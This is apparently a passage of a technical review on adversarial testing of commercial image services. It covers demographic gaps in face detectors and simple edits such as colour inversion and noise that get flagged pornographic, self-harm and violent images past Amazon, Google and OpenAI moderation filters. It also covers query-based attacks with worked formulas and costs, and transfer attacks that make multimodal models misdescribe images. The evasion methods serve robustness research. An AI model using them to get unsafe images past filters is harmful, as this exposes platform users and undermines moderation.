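The models performed worse on masculine-presenting people in 19 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, worse on feminine-presenting people in four, and equally well on both in one. This surprised the researchers, since earlier work on face recognition had mostly found the opposite. They suggest that hair may make a feminine-presenting person's head take up more of the picture, but they had no data to test this. Most of the gender labels record how a person looked to an annotator or an algorithm, which may not match how the person describes themselves.

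Only Casual Conversations had labels for skin type and lighting. The skin labels follow the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by how it reacts to the sun. All six models did worse on the three darker types. In the 2021 figures, the error rate was 9.7% for darker skin and 8.5% for lighter skin. The gap was larger among younger men, with 27 errors for darker skin to every 20 for lighter skin. Dim lighting made every model except YOLO5Face less stable. It also narrowed the gap between skin types, apparently because it made faces of all skin types harder to detect.

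Several of these differences are small. On Adience, another dataset, the error rates were 19.8% for masculine-presenting people and 18.8% for feminine-presenting people. With five million images, a difference of one percentage point can easily be statistically significant and still matter little to a customer. The gap between dim and bright scenes is nearly five points, and a company that installs cameras can address it. Neither paper tests what caused the gaps, though the 2022 paper suggests that pixel brightness may partly explain those in skin type and lighting.

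As a group, the commercial services were more robust overall than the academic models, although MogFace, the newest of the six systems, beat all three commercial services on one dataset. The two groups did not differ systematically in fairness. Dooley and colleagues had expected the commercial services to be fairer, because the companies had publicly promised to treat demographic groups equally and the academic models included no fairness measures.

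### Seven simple changes against moderation filters

Users of a face detector want it to work in fog, but a person uploading a picture may want a moderation filter to fail. Alecci and colleagues made about 600,000 calls to services from Amazon, Google and OpenAI to test how often simple changes cause an image classified as unsafe to be classified as safe. They used seven changes, none of which requires any knowledge of the model: two kinds of blur, two kinds of noise, and three fixed colour changes (inverting the colours as in a photographic negative, converting to greyscale, and swapping the red, green and blue channels).

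To compare providers, the researchers drew 1,000 images at random from a dataset of more than 500,000, in which the unsafe images are pornographic. They first sent the unaltered images to each service and kept only those it flagged, which left 962 for Amazon, 985 for Google and 912 for OpenAI. The attack success rate is the share of these images that the service passed after they were changed. The researchers tested only OpenAI's model on two more datasets, because calls to it are free and running the same test at all three providers would have been expensive. There is therefore more evidence on OpenAI's model, which may not be the one that most needs testing.

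| | Amazon, pornography | Google, pornography | OpenAI, pornography | OpenAI, UnsafeBench | OpenAI, Hateful Memes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images flagged | 962 | 985 | 912 | 704 | 1,337 |
| Colours inverted | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% | 34.66% | 21.47% |
| Greyscale | 1.77% | 1.12% | 4.17% | 16.34% | 13.61% |
| Colour channels swapped | 3.12% | 0.81% | 1.32% | 16.90% | 14.14% |

Amazon's result under colour inversion corresponds to 423 images, against 62 for Google and 74 for OpenAI. The difference between Google and OpenAI is small enough to be chance, but Amazon's gap from both is far too large for that. In the other two rows, Amazon's verdicts barely changed when colours were removed or swapped, so the model does not seem to depend much on natural skin colour. Inversion also swaps light and dark, which probably explains the result. A provider could check for this simply by analysing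 the negative of each upload as well as the original, though this would require a second run and might cause some extra false alarms.

Enough noise or blur will make any image unrecognizable. The team therefore set a minimum similarity between the clean and altered images, measured by multi-scale SSIM, and used the strongest alteration that met it. At a moderate level of similarity, one type of noise got 45.53% of flagged images past Amazon, 31.68% past Google and 30.37% past OpenAI. All three services did badly, and the gap between Amazon's failure rate and the others' was much smaller than under inversion.

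### What counts as unsafe

The rules that Alecci and colleagues used to turn Amazon's labels and Google's ratings into verdicts affect the comparison in different ways.

The rule for Amazon makes evasion hard because an altered image counts as safe only if every moderation label disappears, including the milder ones. In 2019, according to Li and colleagues, Amazon's labels ranged from explicit nudity to swimwear and revealing clothes. An image whose label changed from explicit nudity to revealing clothes would still count as caught, even though many customers would allow it. The choice of labels therefore can't explain Amazon's high failure rate, and a customer who blocks only the explicit labels might see an even higher rate.

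Amazon's default confidence threshold of 50%, on the other hand, could make inversion look more harmful than it is, and the paper does not mention whether the team changed that default. If inversion left many labels just below 50%, a customer could recover them by lowering the threshold, but the published rates don't show how far the confidence fell.

Google's 6.29% may overstate the problem for a customer who also blocks images rated POSSIBLE, though that customer would block more harmless images too. The study does not measure how many harmless images are blocked, because it follows only images that a service had already flagged. A useless filter that flagged every image would therefore have an attack success rate of zero.

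None of this accounts for the gap between 43.97% and 6.29%, but it makes the smaller differences in the table a poor basis for choosing which provider to buy from.

### Results by type of harm

UnsafeBench is a collection of images sorted by type of harm. Alecci and colleagues used the 3,010 images in its sexual, violent and self-harm categories. OpenAI's model flagged 704 of these before they were altered. Averaged over all the changes, self-harm images got past the filter most often, followed by sexual images, which is a concern for platforms with many teenage users. Violent images were usually the hardest to get through.

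All three colour changes worked far better on UnsafeBench than on the pornography set. The filter may be less reliable on UnsafeBench's subjects, or UnsafeBench may contain many borderline images, which need only a small change in score to cross the threshold. The filter flags less than a quarter of the UnsafeBench images, whereas a model is likely to flag explicit pornography with high confidence. The success rates alone can't separate the two explanations, but OpenAI returns confidence scores, so comparing images that started with similar scores would help.

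Hateful Memes, a dataset from Meta, contains memes whose meaning depends on both picture and text, and the researchers present it as a test of such content. But they report that OpenAI's hate and harassment categories work only on text, which is why they had removed hate and other unsupported categories from UnsafeBench. They sent each meme as a single image without a transcript, so the 1,337 memes that the model flagged were presumably flagged for something else, such as violence or sexual content. The 21.47% figure is best read as a result about memes and shows little about how well the service recognises hate.

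The paper reports no notice to Amazon, Google or OpenAI before publication.

### Two earlier tests

In 2019, Li and colleagues tested services from Baidu, Google, Alibaba, Amazon and Microsoft with 300 images, 100 each of pornography, violence and politicians. Like Alecci's team, they kept only the images that a service had flagged. The smallest set was Google's, with 30 violent images. After simple processing such as adding noise or changing the brightness, the services failed to flag approximately 100% of the images they had flagged before. Li and colleagues reported their findings to the providers and describe the replies as positive.

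That figure looks much worse than the 2026 results, but the two measure different things. Li and colleagues increased the strength of adjustable changes until the verdict flipped, so their rate shows how often the filters could be beaten at some strength. Alecci's main comparison limits the damage to the image before counting changed verdicts. When the 2026 team also searched through strengths on OpenAI's model without a similarity limit, the verdict changed at least once for 86% to 100% of the flagged pornographic images, depending on the type of noise or blur. The two studies therefore don't show that filters improved between 2019 and 2026.

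In *Simple Transparent Adversarial Examples*, Borkar and Chen (2021) tested an attack that requires no programming skills. They used a free online editor to add partly transparent white patches to photographs of weapons, then tried the edited images on the demonstration pages of four services. They report attack success rates of 52% against Microsoft, 36% against Google, 9% against Sightengine and 2% against PicPurify. They think the rates differ because Sightengine and PicPurify are built to find weapons, while the Microsoft and Google services label objects of every kind.

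The study lists only 50 altered images for each service. The 9% figure for Sightengine can't be exact, since it would mean 4.5 images. The researchers also adjusted each picture until it fooled the service, and judged themselves whether a person could still recognise the weapon. The study is decent evidence that an amateur can sometimes succeed within a few attempts, but the percentages are too rough to rank the four companies.

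### Whether visible changes are a fair test

Research on adversarial images usually requires changes too small to notice, so that the change cannot justify the model's mistake. By that standard, heavy noise and inverted colours look unfair as tests because anyone can see them. The provider never claimed that its model could handle photographic negatives, and the training data may have included very few of them.

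This objection fails for moderation because the provider does not choose what people upload. Someone trying to post a forbidden picture has no reason to make the alteration invisible. Viewers only need to be able to understand the picture, and they can turn a negative back into a normal photograph on their phones. Borkar and Chen add that changes anyone can make with a free tool are more likely to occur in practice than those that require machine learning expertise. A filter that handles subtle perturbations well but misses negatives would still let forbidden pictures through.

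The objection is stronger for services that nobody has much reason to fool. A shop that uses image labels to sort its own product photos will probably never upload a negative, so it would learn much more from a test of blur and poor lighting. Whether a change is a fair test therefore depends on who supplies the images and why.

Even for moderation filters, a fair test needs evidence that people can still recognise the altered picture. If they can't, the filter was right to let it through. Alecci and colleagues state, plausibly, that content stays recognisable after the fixed colour changes, but they report no trial with viewers. For noise and blur they rely on the similarity score, which is calculated from pixels. Showing a sample of the altered images to a few dozen people would test whether ordinary pictures stay recognisable. Such a trial is harder to run with images of pornography and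 self-harm, since the viewers would need to consent and might need support afterwards.

The rates also don't measure how often people upload altered images. A result of 43.97% means that Amazon's filter passed that share of the flagged images after they were inverted. If one upload in 100,000 is inverted, the effect on what users see is tiny, at least until people learn that the trick works. None of these studies measured how common altered uploads are on real platforms. A platform's own logs would be the natural source for that figure.

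Visible changes are also easier to defend against. Software can recognise a negative or a picture full of specks far more easily than a perturbation of a few steps per pixel, and a platform can send such pictures to a human moderator without first classifying their content automatically. Alibaba offered manual review of suspicious images in 2019, and Li and colleagues excluded those images from their test. Alecci and colleagues likewise recommend combining several checks and passing uncertain cases to people. Extra checks cost money and delay innocent uploads, so a platform would have to weigh them against the number of altered pictures it receives.

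## Adversarial images found by repeated queries

A tester can use each of the service's replies to choose the next change to an image, rather than preparing every image in advance. This search can find an adversarial image with only black-box access, but it may take thousands of calls for each original image.

### Measuring a slope from outside

Imagine a picture with only two pixel values, both between 0 and 1, for which the service gives the correct label a score of 0.60. To lower that score, the tester needs to know how it responds to each value. The two rates of change together form the gradient. An outside tester can measure it by finite differences, which means moving one value at a time up and down by a small step h and comparing the scores:

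slope for value i = [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here f is the score for the correct label, and eᵢ means that only value i changes. Suppose the true gradient is (−2, 1) and h is 0.1. Raising the first value gives a score of 0.40 and lowering it gives 0.80, so the slope is −0.40/0.20, or −2. For the second value the scores are 0.70 and 0.50, so the slope is 1, and the four queries together give the whole gradient.

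The tester therefore raises the first value and lowers the second. If the perturbation budget ε is 0.05, moving both values by that much lowers the score by 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, to 0.45. In a real model the slopes change as the image changes, so the tester takes small steps and measures the slopes again after each one, until another label scores higher than the correct one.

Real pictures have too many values for this method to be practical. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so estimating a single gradient at two queries per value takes 301,056 queries. At one second per query, one step takes about three and a half days. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives the figure for a picture of 299 by 299 pixels as 536,406 queries.

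### Estimating the slope from random directions

Ilyas and colleagues get round the problem by changing all the pixel values at once. They add a faint random pattern u to the picture, subtract the same pattern from the original, and compare the two scores. With n patterns, the estimate is

gradient ≈ (1/(2nσ)) Σ uᵢ[f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)]

where σ sets the strength of the patterns. The bracket measures how much the score rises along a pattern. Multiplying by the pattern turns that into a guess about every pixel value, and averaging many guesses cancels much of the error.

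In the two-pixel picture with σ = 0.1, the pattern (1, −1) gives scores of 0.30 and 0.90, from which the formula estimates the gradient as (−3, 3). The pattern (1, 1) gives scores of 0.50 and 0.70 and an estimate of (−1, −1), whose second value has the wrong sign. The two estimates average to the true gradient, (−2, 1), because their errors happen to cancel exactly. With random patterns, the estimate is right only on average, and its error shrinks as n grows.

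The attack needs fewer queries because it accepts a poor estimate of the slopes. Ilyas and colleagues used only 50 altered images per estimate. They then ignored the size of each slope, moved every pixel value by a small fixed amount in the direction given by the slope's sign, and pulled back any value that had gone beyond ε. Many of the signs must have been wrong, but a search can succeed despite that. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that getting the signs right for just the 20–30% of values with the steepest slopes gives success rates above 70% on standard datasets.

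Ilyas and colleagues tested the method on a local copy of InceptionV3 with 1,000 photographs and ε = 0.05, or about 13 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale. They took on the hard task of making the model give each photograph a particular wrong label, chosen at random. They succeeded for 99.2% of the photographs, with a median of 11,550 queries. At 50 queries per gradient estimate, that is about 230 steps, and it is a small fraction of the queries needed to compute one exact gradient.

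### Random search

A tester can also search without a gradient by trying random changes to the image and keeping only those that move the score the right way. SimBA, introduced in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), picks a direction from a fixed set, such as a single pixel value, and tries adding and subtracting a small amount.

Square Attack changes larger areas. It first covers the picture in faint vertical stripes, because many image classifiers are sensitive to fine patterns, and then tries square patches of altered colour at random positions. It keeps a patch if the margin shrinks:

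margin = score of the correct label − highest score of any other label

If the correct label scores 0.62 and the runner-up 0.21, the margin is 0.41. A patch that changes the scores to 0.58 and 0.24 reduces the margin to 0.34, so the search keeps that patch and builds on it. Once the margin is below zero, the model's top answer is wrong. *PuriDefense* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes Square Attack as the leading score-based method and a common benchmark for robustness.

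Some searches save queries by considering only the largest changes that the budget, ε, allows. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GreedyPixel*, examined 1,000 adversarial images from AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and found that 70.43% of the changes were exactly +ε or −ε. GreedyPixel takes one pixel at a time, tries all eight combinations of +ε and −ε for its red, green and blue values, and keeps the best. A single pass over a 224 by 224 image would still take 401,408 queries, more than finite differences would need, so the method uses a surrogate model to decide which pixels to try first.

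### Skiers labelled as a dog

Google's Vision API returns scores for only some labels, and the number of labels varies from picture to picture. This makes it harder to get a particular wrong label. For example, a tester who wants the API to label a photograph of skiers "dog" has no "dog" score to increase.

Ilyas and colleagues solved this by starting from a photograph of a dog. They moved its pixel values as close to those of the skiing photograph as they could while "dog" stayed on the list. Then they used the random-direction estimate to raise the score for "dog" so that they could move closer again. They repeated both steps until the picture looked like the skiers and no pixel value differed from the skiing photograph by more than 0.1 (about 25 on a 255-point scale). Google's demonstration page labelled the result "Dog" with a score of 91%.

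The same reply included "Snow" at 84%, "Winter" at 67% and "Ice" at 65%, so the service had still recognised much of the scene. The error would have given a wrong result to a customer searching for pictures of dogs, but a customer searching for snow would not have noticed it.

The skiing photograph is the only Google example in the paper, which gives no success rate for the service. The test showed that such an attack was possible in late 2017, but not how often it would work. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that this one image took about 20,000 queries. Ilyas and colleagues measured a success rate on InceptionV3 instead. When they used only its top label and that label's score, they succeeded for 93.6% of images, with a median of 49,624 queries, more than four times the number they needed with all the scores.

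### When the service returns only a label

When an API returns only labels, a small change to a picture usually leaves the label the same, so there is no slope to measure. Ilyas and colleagues built a substitute for the score by making 50 slightly noisy copies of an altered picture and checking how often the copies kept the wrong label. Noise often changes the label of a picture near the edge of the "dog" region but not of one deep inside it.

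Each substitute score takes 50 queries, and each gradient estimate uses 50 scores, so one step takes 2,500 queries. The method succeeded for 90% of 100 images, but the median was 2.7 million queries per image. Ilyas and colleagues quote a price of $2.40 per 1,000 calls for a commercial nudity detector of the time. At that price, 2.7 million queries would cost about $6,500.

The Boundary Attack, which another team published at about the same time, needs no substitute score. It relies on the decision boundary, the set of pictures at which the model's answer flips from right to wrong. The tester starts with a picture that the model already gets wrong, such as a photograph of something else, then repeatedly takes a small random step sideways along the boundary and a small step towards the original photograph. If the answer is still wrong, the tester keeps the new picture, and otherwise they return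 to the previous one. The picture slowly comes to resemble the original while the model continues to misclassify it. Most of the sideways steps achieve little because they are random.

HopSkipJump chooses its steps more carefully. It begins with a binary search between the original and the misclassified picture, repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the boundary. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two pictures. The method then adds many faint random patterns to the picture at that point, one at a time, and averages them, giving a positive sign to those that keep the answer wrong and a negative sign to those that restore the right answer. The average points away from the region of correct answers, much like the estimate of Ilyas and colleagues, but it is computed from right or wrong answers instead of differences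 in scores. The method takes a step in that direction, runs another binary search back towards the original, and repeats from a closer point on the boundary.

Guo and colleagues called HopSkipJump the most advanced label-only attack in 2024, but it does much worse in newer comparisons. RayS, an older method, searches only patterns in which every pixel value changes by the same amount, up or down. It reverses the direction for half the picture, then for smaller and smaller parts, and keeps each reversal that brings the decision boundary closer. ADBA speeds this up by comparing two candidate patterns directly instead of measuring the exact distance to the boundary for each. Liu and colleagues tested these methods and their own on ResNet-50 with 200 images and ε = 0.05, counting any wrong label as a success.

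| Query budget per image | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |

The method that Liu and colleagues propose works well with few queries mainly because of its starting pattern. This pattern favours the scales of detail to which classifiers are most sensitive, and choosing it takes no queries. On ResNet-50, the average pixel change needed to cross the decision boundary was 0.078 of the full range along that pattern, compared with 0.363 along random Gaussian noise. The later search also treats neighbouring pixels with the same direction of change as one block, which leaves far fewer choices to test.

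*SoK* (2023), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, warns that new methods can look better than they are because the older methods they are compared with have less information. That may apply here, since HopSkipJump starts with no information about what classifiers are sensitive to. It also seems poorly suited to a limit on how much any one pixel value can change. Its success rate was 23.0% with 3,000 queries and 21.0% with 5,000. Extending the same search can't undo a success, so the two figures must come from separate runs, and differences of a few points between methods mean little.

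The much larger gaps in the table show that a robustness result can depend heavily on the attack method. With the same model, images and budget, HopSkipJump leaves about four-fifths of the photographs apparently safe, while another method leaves 2.5%. A tester who ran only HopSkipJump would have reported a very robust model. Only a certificate, a guarantee covering every change below a given size, could establish that no error exists.

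### What offline tests leave out

Most research on these searches uses models on the researchers' own computers. In *Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022) argue that such tests overstate how well the same searches would work through a cloud API. The paper, last revised in March 2025, lists SimBA, Square Attack and several more recent methods among those affected.

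Part of the problem is that JPEG compression can degrade a perturbation on its way to a cloud service, whereas offline tests feed the perturbation straight into the model.

Local models also accept pixel values that an image file cannot store. The Bandits Attack, a gradient-estimation method that reuses what it learned in the previous step, does not keep pixel values between 0 and 255, so some of its "successful" images could never be uploaded. Ordinary image files also store only whole numbers, so very small changes can be lost. In their offline test, Ilyas and colleagues used patterns with a typical strength of 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Rounding would erase the change in roughly 95% of the pixel values of an unaltered photograph. A tester working through an API therefore needs stronger patterns, which give a less precise estimate of the slope.

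Resizing probably matters most. Many offline tests shrink the photograph first and perturb the small version, which gives the search fewer values to explore but assumes that the tester knows the model's input size. A tester who perturbs the full-size upload may waste most of their effort. Suppose a service uses plain bilinear interpolation to shrink a photograph from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 224 by 224. Each new pixel is a blend of at most four old ones, so the small picture depends on at most 200,704 of the million original pixels. Changing the other 80% has no effect, so their measured slope is zero.

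To measure the effect, Wu and colleagues built DeepAPI, an open-source image classification service that runs three well-known models, and deployed it on Microsoft's cloud. They attacked 1,000 photographs with ε = 0.05 and up to 1,000 queries each, both locally and through the API. The Bandits Attack had a significantly lower success rate through the API than on local models. Square Attack also succeeded less often and needed more queries. SimBA succeeded for only about 5% of images in either setting.

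The query budget is a likely cause of SimBA's low rate. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* allowed SimBA up to 10,000 steps when any wrong label would do, while Wu and colleagues stopped after 1,000 queries. Encoding or resizing can't be the cause, because the rate was just as low locally.

Running known models behind DeepAPI isolated the effect of the upload process well, but it does not show how often the attacks would succeed against Google or Amazon, whose models, thresholds and label lists all differ. Working through an API may also be less of a disadvantage if the tester can determine how the service prepares its images. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini agree that earlier studies wrongly treated the model as if it stood alone, but add that an attacker who knows the preprocessing steps can be much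 more effective. For example, a tester could upload a picture already at the size the model expects.

*How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) finds that the usual measure of an attack, its success rate, leaves out too much. It compares SimBA, Square Attack and its own method on how well the altered images withstand compression, how easily software detects them, and how visible the changes are. The established methods did well on some of these measures by doing worse on others.

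Providers can make the search harder by adding randomness. Guo and colleagues propose cleaning different patches of each upload with randomly chosen filters, so that the same picture gets slightly different scores on successive calls. The tester then can't tell whether a score fell because of their change or because of the filters. In the two-pixel example, a pattern of strength 0.001 along (1, −1) changes the score by 0.006 between the two calls, and random variation of 0.01 would hide that. The tester could still recover the slope by averaging, but this would take more calls. A filter that always treats a given picture the same way gives much less protection, because the search adapts to it.

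### Time and cost

According to Wu and colleagues, a local model on a graphics processor can answer more than 100 queries a second, while a cloud API typically takes 0.5 to 2 seconds per query. At these speeds, testing 1,000 images with 1,000 queries each takes less than three hours locally, but between 5.8 and 23 days through an API if the queries are sent one at a time.

They put the price at around $1 per 1,000 calls, using Google Cloud Vision as an example, so the million calls would cost about $1,000. At the prices Dooley and colleagues paid in 2021, they would cost roughly $840 at Amazon and $1,430 at Google. Anyone planning a test should check the provider's current prices, but a company or a funded research group can probably afford the total. That total covers one method at one setting on one service, so comparing four methods on three services would cost about $12,000.

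A test costs the full amount only if nearly every search fails, as with SimBA. A better method finishes early on most images. On ResNet-50 with a budget of 1,000 queries, the method of Liu and colleagues succeeded for 97.5% of images, averaging 131 queries per success. If it did equally well on a commercial service, testing 1,000 images would require about 153,000 calls, which would cost around $150 and take between 21 hours and three and a half days.

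Making calls in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the bill. Wu and colleagues attacked many images at once, sending each image's next query without waiting for the others. This cut the total time by a factor of five on average, with no significant change in the success rate or the number of queries. With that speed-up, the million calls would take between one and five days. The speed-up depends on how many machines the provider assigns, and a limit on each customer's call rate could remove most of it.

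Sending queries for the same image in parallel is harder, because a search usually needs one reply before it can choose the next change. The random-direction estimate suits this approach because all 50 queries in a group are independent. A search of 11,550 queries takes 1.6 to 6.4 hours in sequence, but would take two to eight minutes if the service answered each group of 50 at once. For Square Attack, Wu and colleagues tested a batch of patches in parallel, then combined all those that reduced the margin. Their parallel version of the Bandits Attack found an adversarial image in a case where the ordinary version had failed after 1,000 queries. A burst of nearly identical pictures is also easier for a provider to notice, if it looks for them.

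### Tests on commercial services in 2025 and 2026

Liu and colleagues tested their label-only method on the image-labelling services of Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu, using random ImageNet photographs. They report that it needed only 10 to 20 queries, while ADBA needed tens or hundreds. On Tencent's service, with pixel changes of up to 0.1, the method's success rate was more than 44 percentage points higher than ADBA's. They compared it only with ADBA because of the cost of API calls.

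Twenty queries cost about two cents, so this result seems to contradict the warning from Wu and colleagues, but the two tests differ. This one used a limit of 0.1, twice the limit used on DeepAPI, and a much more efficient search. Its patterns also form blocks of neighbouring pixels, which probably survive resizing and compression better than scattered changes do. Wu and colleagues were right that researchers can't assume an offline success rate will carry over to a cloud service, but their results for three older methods no longer support the broader conclusion that online attacks pose only a limited threat.

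Comparing the 10 to 20 queries with the 20,000 for the skiing photograph also isn't a fair measure of progress, because Liu and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success, whereas Ilyas and colleagues needed the label "dog". For most photographs, very few of the many small changes that cause an error will produce a particular wrong label.

The definition of an error matters even more for commercial services, whose labels often differ from a dataset's even for unaltered images. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025), which built its adversarial images on other models, measured how often four services classified the unaltered images correctly. The rate was 81.3% for Alibaba, 47.0% for Tencent and 48.5% for Baidu. Counting the original errors as successes, as Goodman and colleagues seem to have done with blur,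 would give a success rate above 50% on both Tencent and Baidu before any attack.

*DP-TRAE* (2025) describes a way for people to protect their own photographs from automatic recognition and remove the protection later. The method starts with a perturbation computed on models the researchers control and then refines it with queries. On Baidu's object recognition service, it caused errors in the top three categories for 46 of 50 images (92%). Many of these were already misclassified before the queries finished, so much of the success came from the starting perturbation.

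Small samples like this one have been common for years. *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (2020) compared its method with several others on Imagga's service using 20 images and at most 500 queries per image. Each image therefore accounts for five percentage points of the success rate. Testing one method took at most 10,000 calls, or about $10 at the price that Wu and colleagues give. A test on several hundred images would have been affordable and made the comparison between methods far more reliable.

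## Adversarial images built on other models

A search that relies on the service's replies costs money and leaves the provider with many nearly identical pictures. A tester can avoid both by optimising the adversarial image against other models, called surrogates, and uploading only the finished picture, so the provider may receive a single query. This can work because an image that fools one model often fools others too, a property called transferability.

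Goodman and colleagues had to query the service to train their surrogate, but the 2026 attacks described here use models that anyone can download. Attackers can calculate the exact gradient of these models at every step without querying the service.

### Steering one picture towards another

Most of these attacks target general multimodal models. The tester chooses a source image, such as a butterfly, and a target image, such as a person asleep among cats. The tester then tries to alter the butterfly photograph slightly so that the model describes the person and the cats.

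The surrogates are image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers called features. Pictures with similar content get similar features. Let gₘ(x) be the features that surrogate m computes for image x, t the target image and M the number of surrogates. The tester looks for the perturbation δ that gives the highest value of

(1/M) Σₘ cos( gₘ(x + δ), gₘ(t) ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here ε is the most that any pixel value can change. The cosine measures how alike two lists of features are, and it is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose an encoder had only two features and gave the butterfly (1, 0) and the sleeper (0, 1), so their similarity is 0. A perturbation that moves the butterfly's features to (0.6, 0.8) raises the similarity to 0.8, even if people still see a butterfly.

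With only one surrogate, the search tends to find patterns that exploit that model's quirks. Averaging scores across several surrogates makes this less likely. A pattern that scores 0.9 on one surrogate and 0.1 on another averages 0.5, so it ranks below a pattern that scores 0.7 on both. A pattern that works on several different models is more likely to work on one the tester has never seen.

Varied crops help for a similar reason. At each step the software randomly cuts out and resizes parts of the pictures, so a pattern that works only in one exact position has little effect. This also makes the finished image more likely to work after the service resizes it.

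*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on six commercial models. The attack succeeded for 81.4% of images with three surrogate models, 70% to 75% with two, and 60.0% with one. Using ten crops per step instead of three raised the success rate from 71.7% to 81.4%, but also raised the time per image from 86 to 245 seconds on one graphics card. At the slower speed, 1,000 images take nearly three days. The tester can then send the same files to every provider.

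Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that many multimodal large language models (MLLMs) are built on ready-made image encoders and may inherit their flaws. This is a plausible reason for a commercial model to share weaknesses with free ones, but outsiders can't check which encoder a closed model uses.

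The resemblance also has limits. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, gave the same picture to ten encoders and found that they focused on different parts of it. Their attack therefore looks for the regions that matter most by covering parts of each picture in turn and checking how a model's description changes. One version does this on an openly available model, without querying the target in advance. It succeeded for 93% of images on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another version sends 121 queries per image to the target itself. Its success rates were four to six percentage points higher, but with only 100 images per model, that gain could be chance.

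### Success judged by a language model

A classifier's label either matches the target or doesn't, but a multimodal model's description can match partly, as when it describes three sheep in a trailer and the target is a photograph of sheep in a field. The researchers therefore use another language model to judge how close the match is. They have the model under test describe the altered image and the target image, and the judge scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1 without seeing either image.

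Nie and colleagues published their judge prompt, in which they instruct the judge to ignore wording and minor details. On their scale, 0.5 to 0.7 means the same subject with a different perspective or missing details, and 0.3 to 0.5 means the same general theme but different descriptions. They count a score above 0.5 as a success. Jia and colleagues, who use GPT-4o as the judge, also accept exactly 0.5, which could matter if the judge tends to give round scores. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy accept a score of 0.3.

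A reported success rate means little without its threshold, because the choice of threshold can change the rate greatly. The version of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack that queries the target has a success rate of 97% on GPT-5 at a threshold of 0.3. The same descriptions give 69% at 0.5, 45% at 0.7 and 28% at 0.8. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates at the same four thresholds are 70%, 31%, 11% and 7%.

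A lower threshold may be reasonable. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy had three people assess 300 descriptions without knowing the judge's decisions. Their majority view agreed with the judge in 93.7% of cases, and they counted slightly fewer successes than the judge did (77.7% against 79.3%). This suggests that 0.3 is close to the threshold people would use, and that 0.5 may reject many descriptions they would accept. However, the check covered only one attack, and the threshold that best matches human judgment might differ for another judge with different instructions.

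A description that people accept may still match the target image only loosely. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also gave each target image three keywords and checked how many of them GPT-5's descriptions mentioned or implied. The version of the attack that sends no queries in advance usually conveyed the subject but rarely the whole scene. With it, 88% of descriptions matched at least one keyword, 35% matched two and 19% matched all three.

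Nie and colleagues' examples show what a loose match looks like. They altered a photograph of a motorboat to resemble sheep in a grassy field. GPT-5.4 described three sheep looking out of a trailer, and several models described the sheep in a vehicle with the boat's Yamaha logo. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 described sheep inside a speedboat and called the picture surreal and edited. A customer who read that description would know something was wrong, but the similarity score does not account for such warnings.

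### Success rates on commercial models

All three studies use source images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and target images from MSCOCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. Their main tests all set ε at 16 steps out of 255.

| | Nie and colleagues | Jia and colleagues | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 10 | 5, in August 2026 | 3 |
| Image pairs per model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
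| Score that counts as success | above 0.5 | 0.5 or more | 0.3 or more |
| Average for their own attack | 77.1% | 66.7% | 79.3%, without advance queries |
| Average for the strongest rival | 65.5% | 45.2% | 65.3% |

Nie and colleagues emphasize their gains over two weaker methods from 2025, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which averaged 36.2% and 44.0%. The gain over the strongest competing method, the improved M-Attack-V2, is 11.6 points, which is still a clear improvement but much smaller than the gains they emphasize.

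Some of their ten "frontier" models are also less powerful than their labels suggest. The one labelled Gemini 3.1 is Flash-Lite, a cheaper version, and the one labelled Claude 4.6 is Sonnet rather than the larger Opus. The main results list Grok 4.3, but the appendix gives the identifier of Grok 4.1, so readers can't tell which one the team tested.

Jia and colleagues attacked newer models, succeeding for 55.7% of images on GPT-5.6 Luna, 59.6% on GPT-5.6 Terra, 61.4% on GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

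All of these rates depend heavily on the perturbation budget. On six models, the attack of Nie and colleagues averaged 47.7% with a budget of 8 steps, 67.3% with 12 and 81.4% with 16. Every individual rate for the two smaller budgets is a whole number, which suggests the team tested about 100 images at those budgets instead of 1,000. The budget mattered even more in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where no attack exceeded 5% with 8 steps and their own reached 70% with 16.

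Nie and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, but their evidence is the average size of the pixel changes. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report a PSNR of about 30 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of 8 steps per pixel value. A change of that size may be invisible in foliage but visible against a clear sky. Neither study reports asking people whether they could see the changes.

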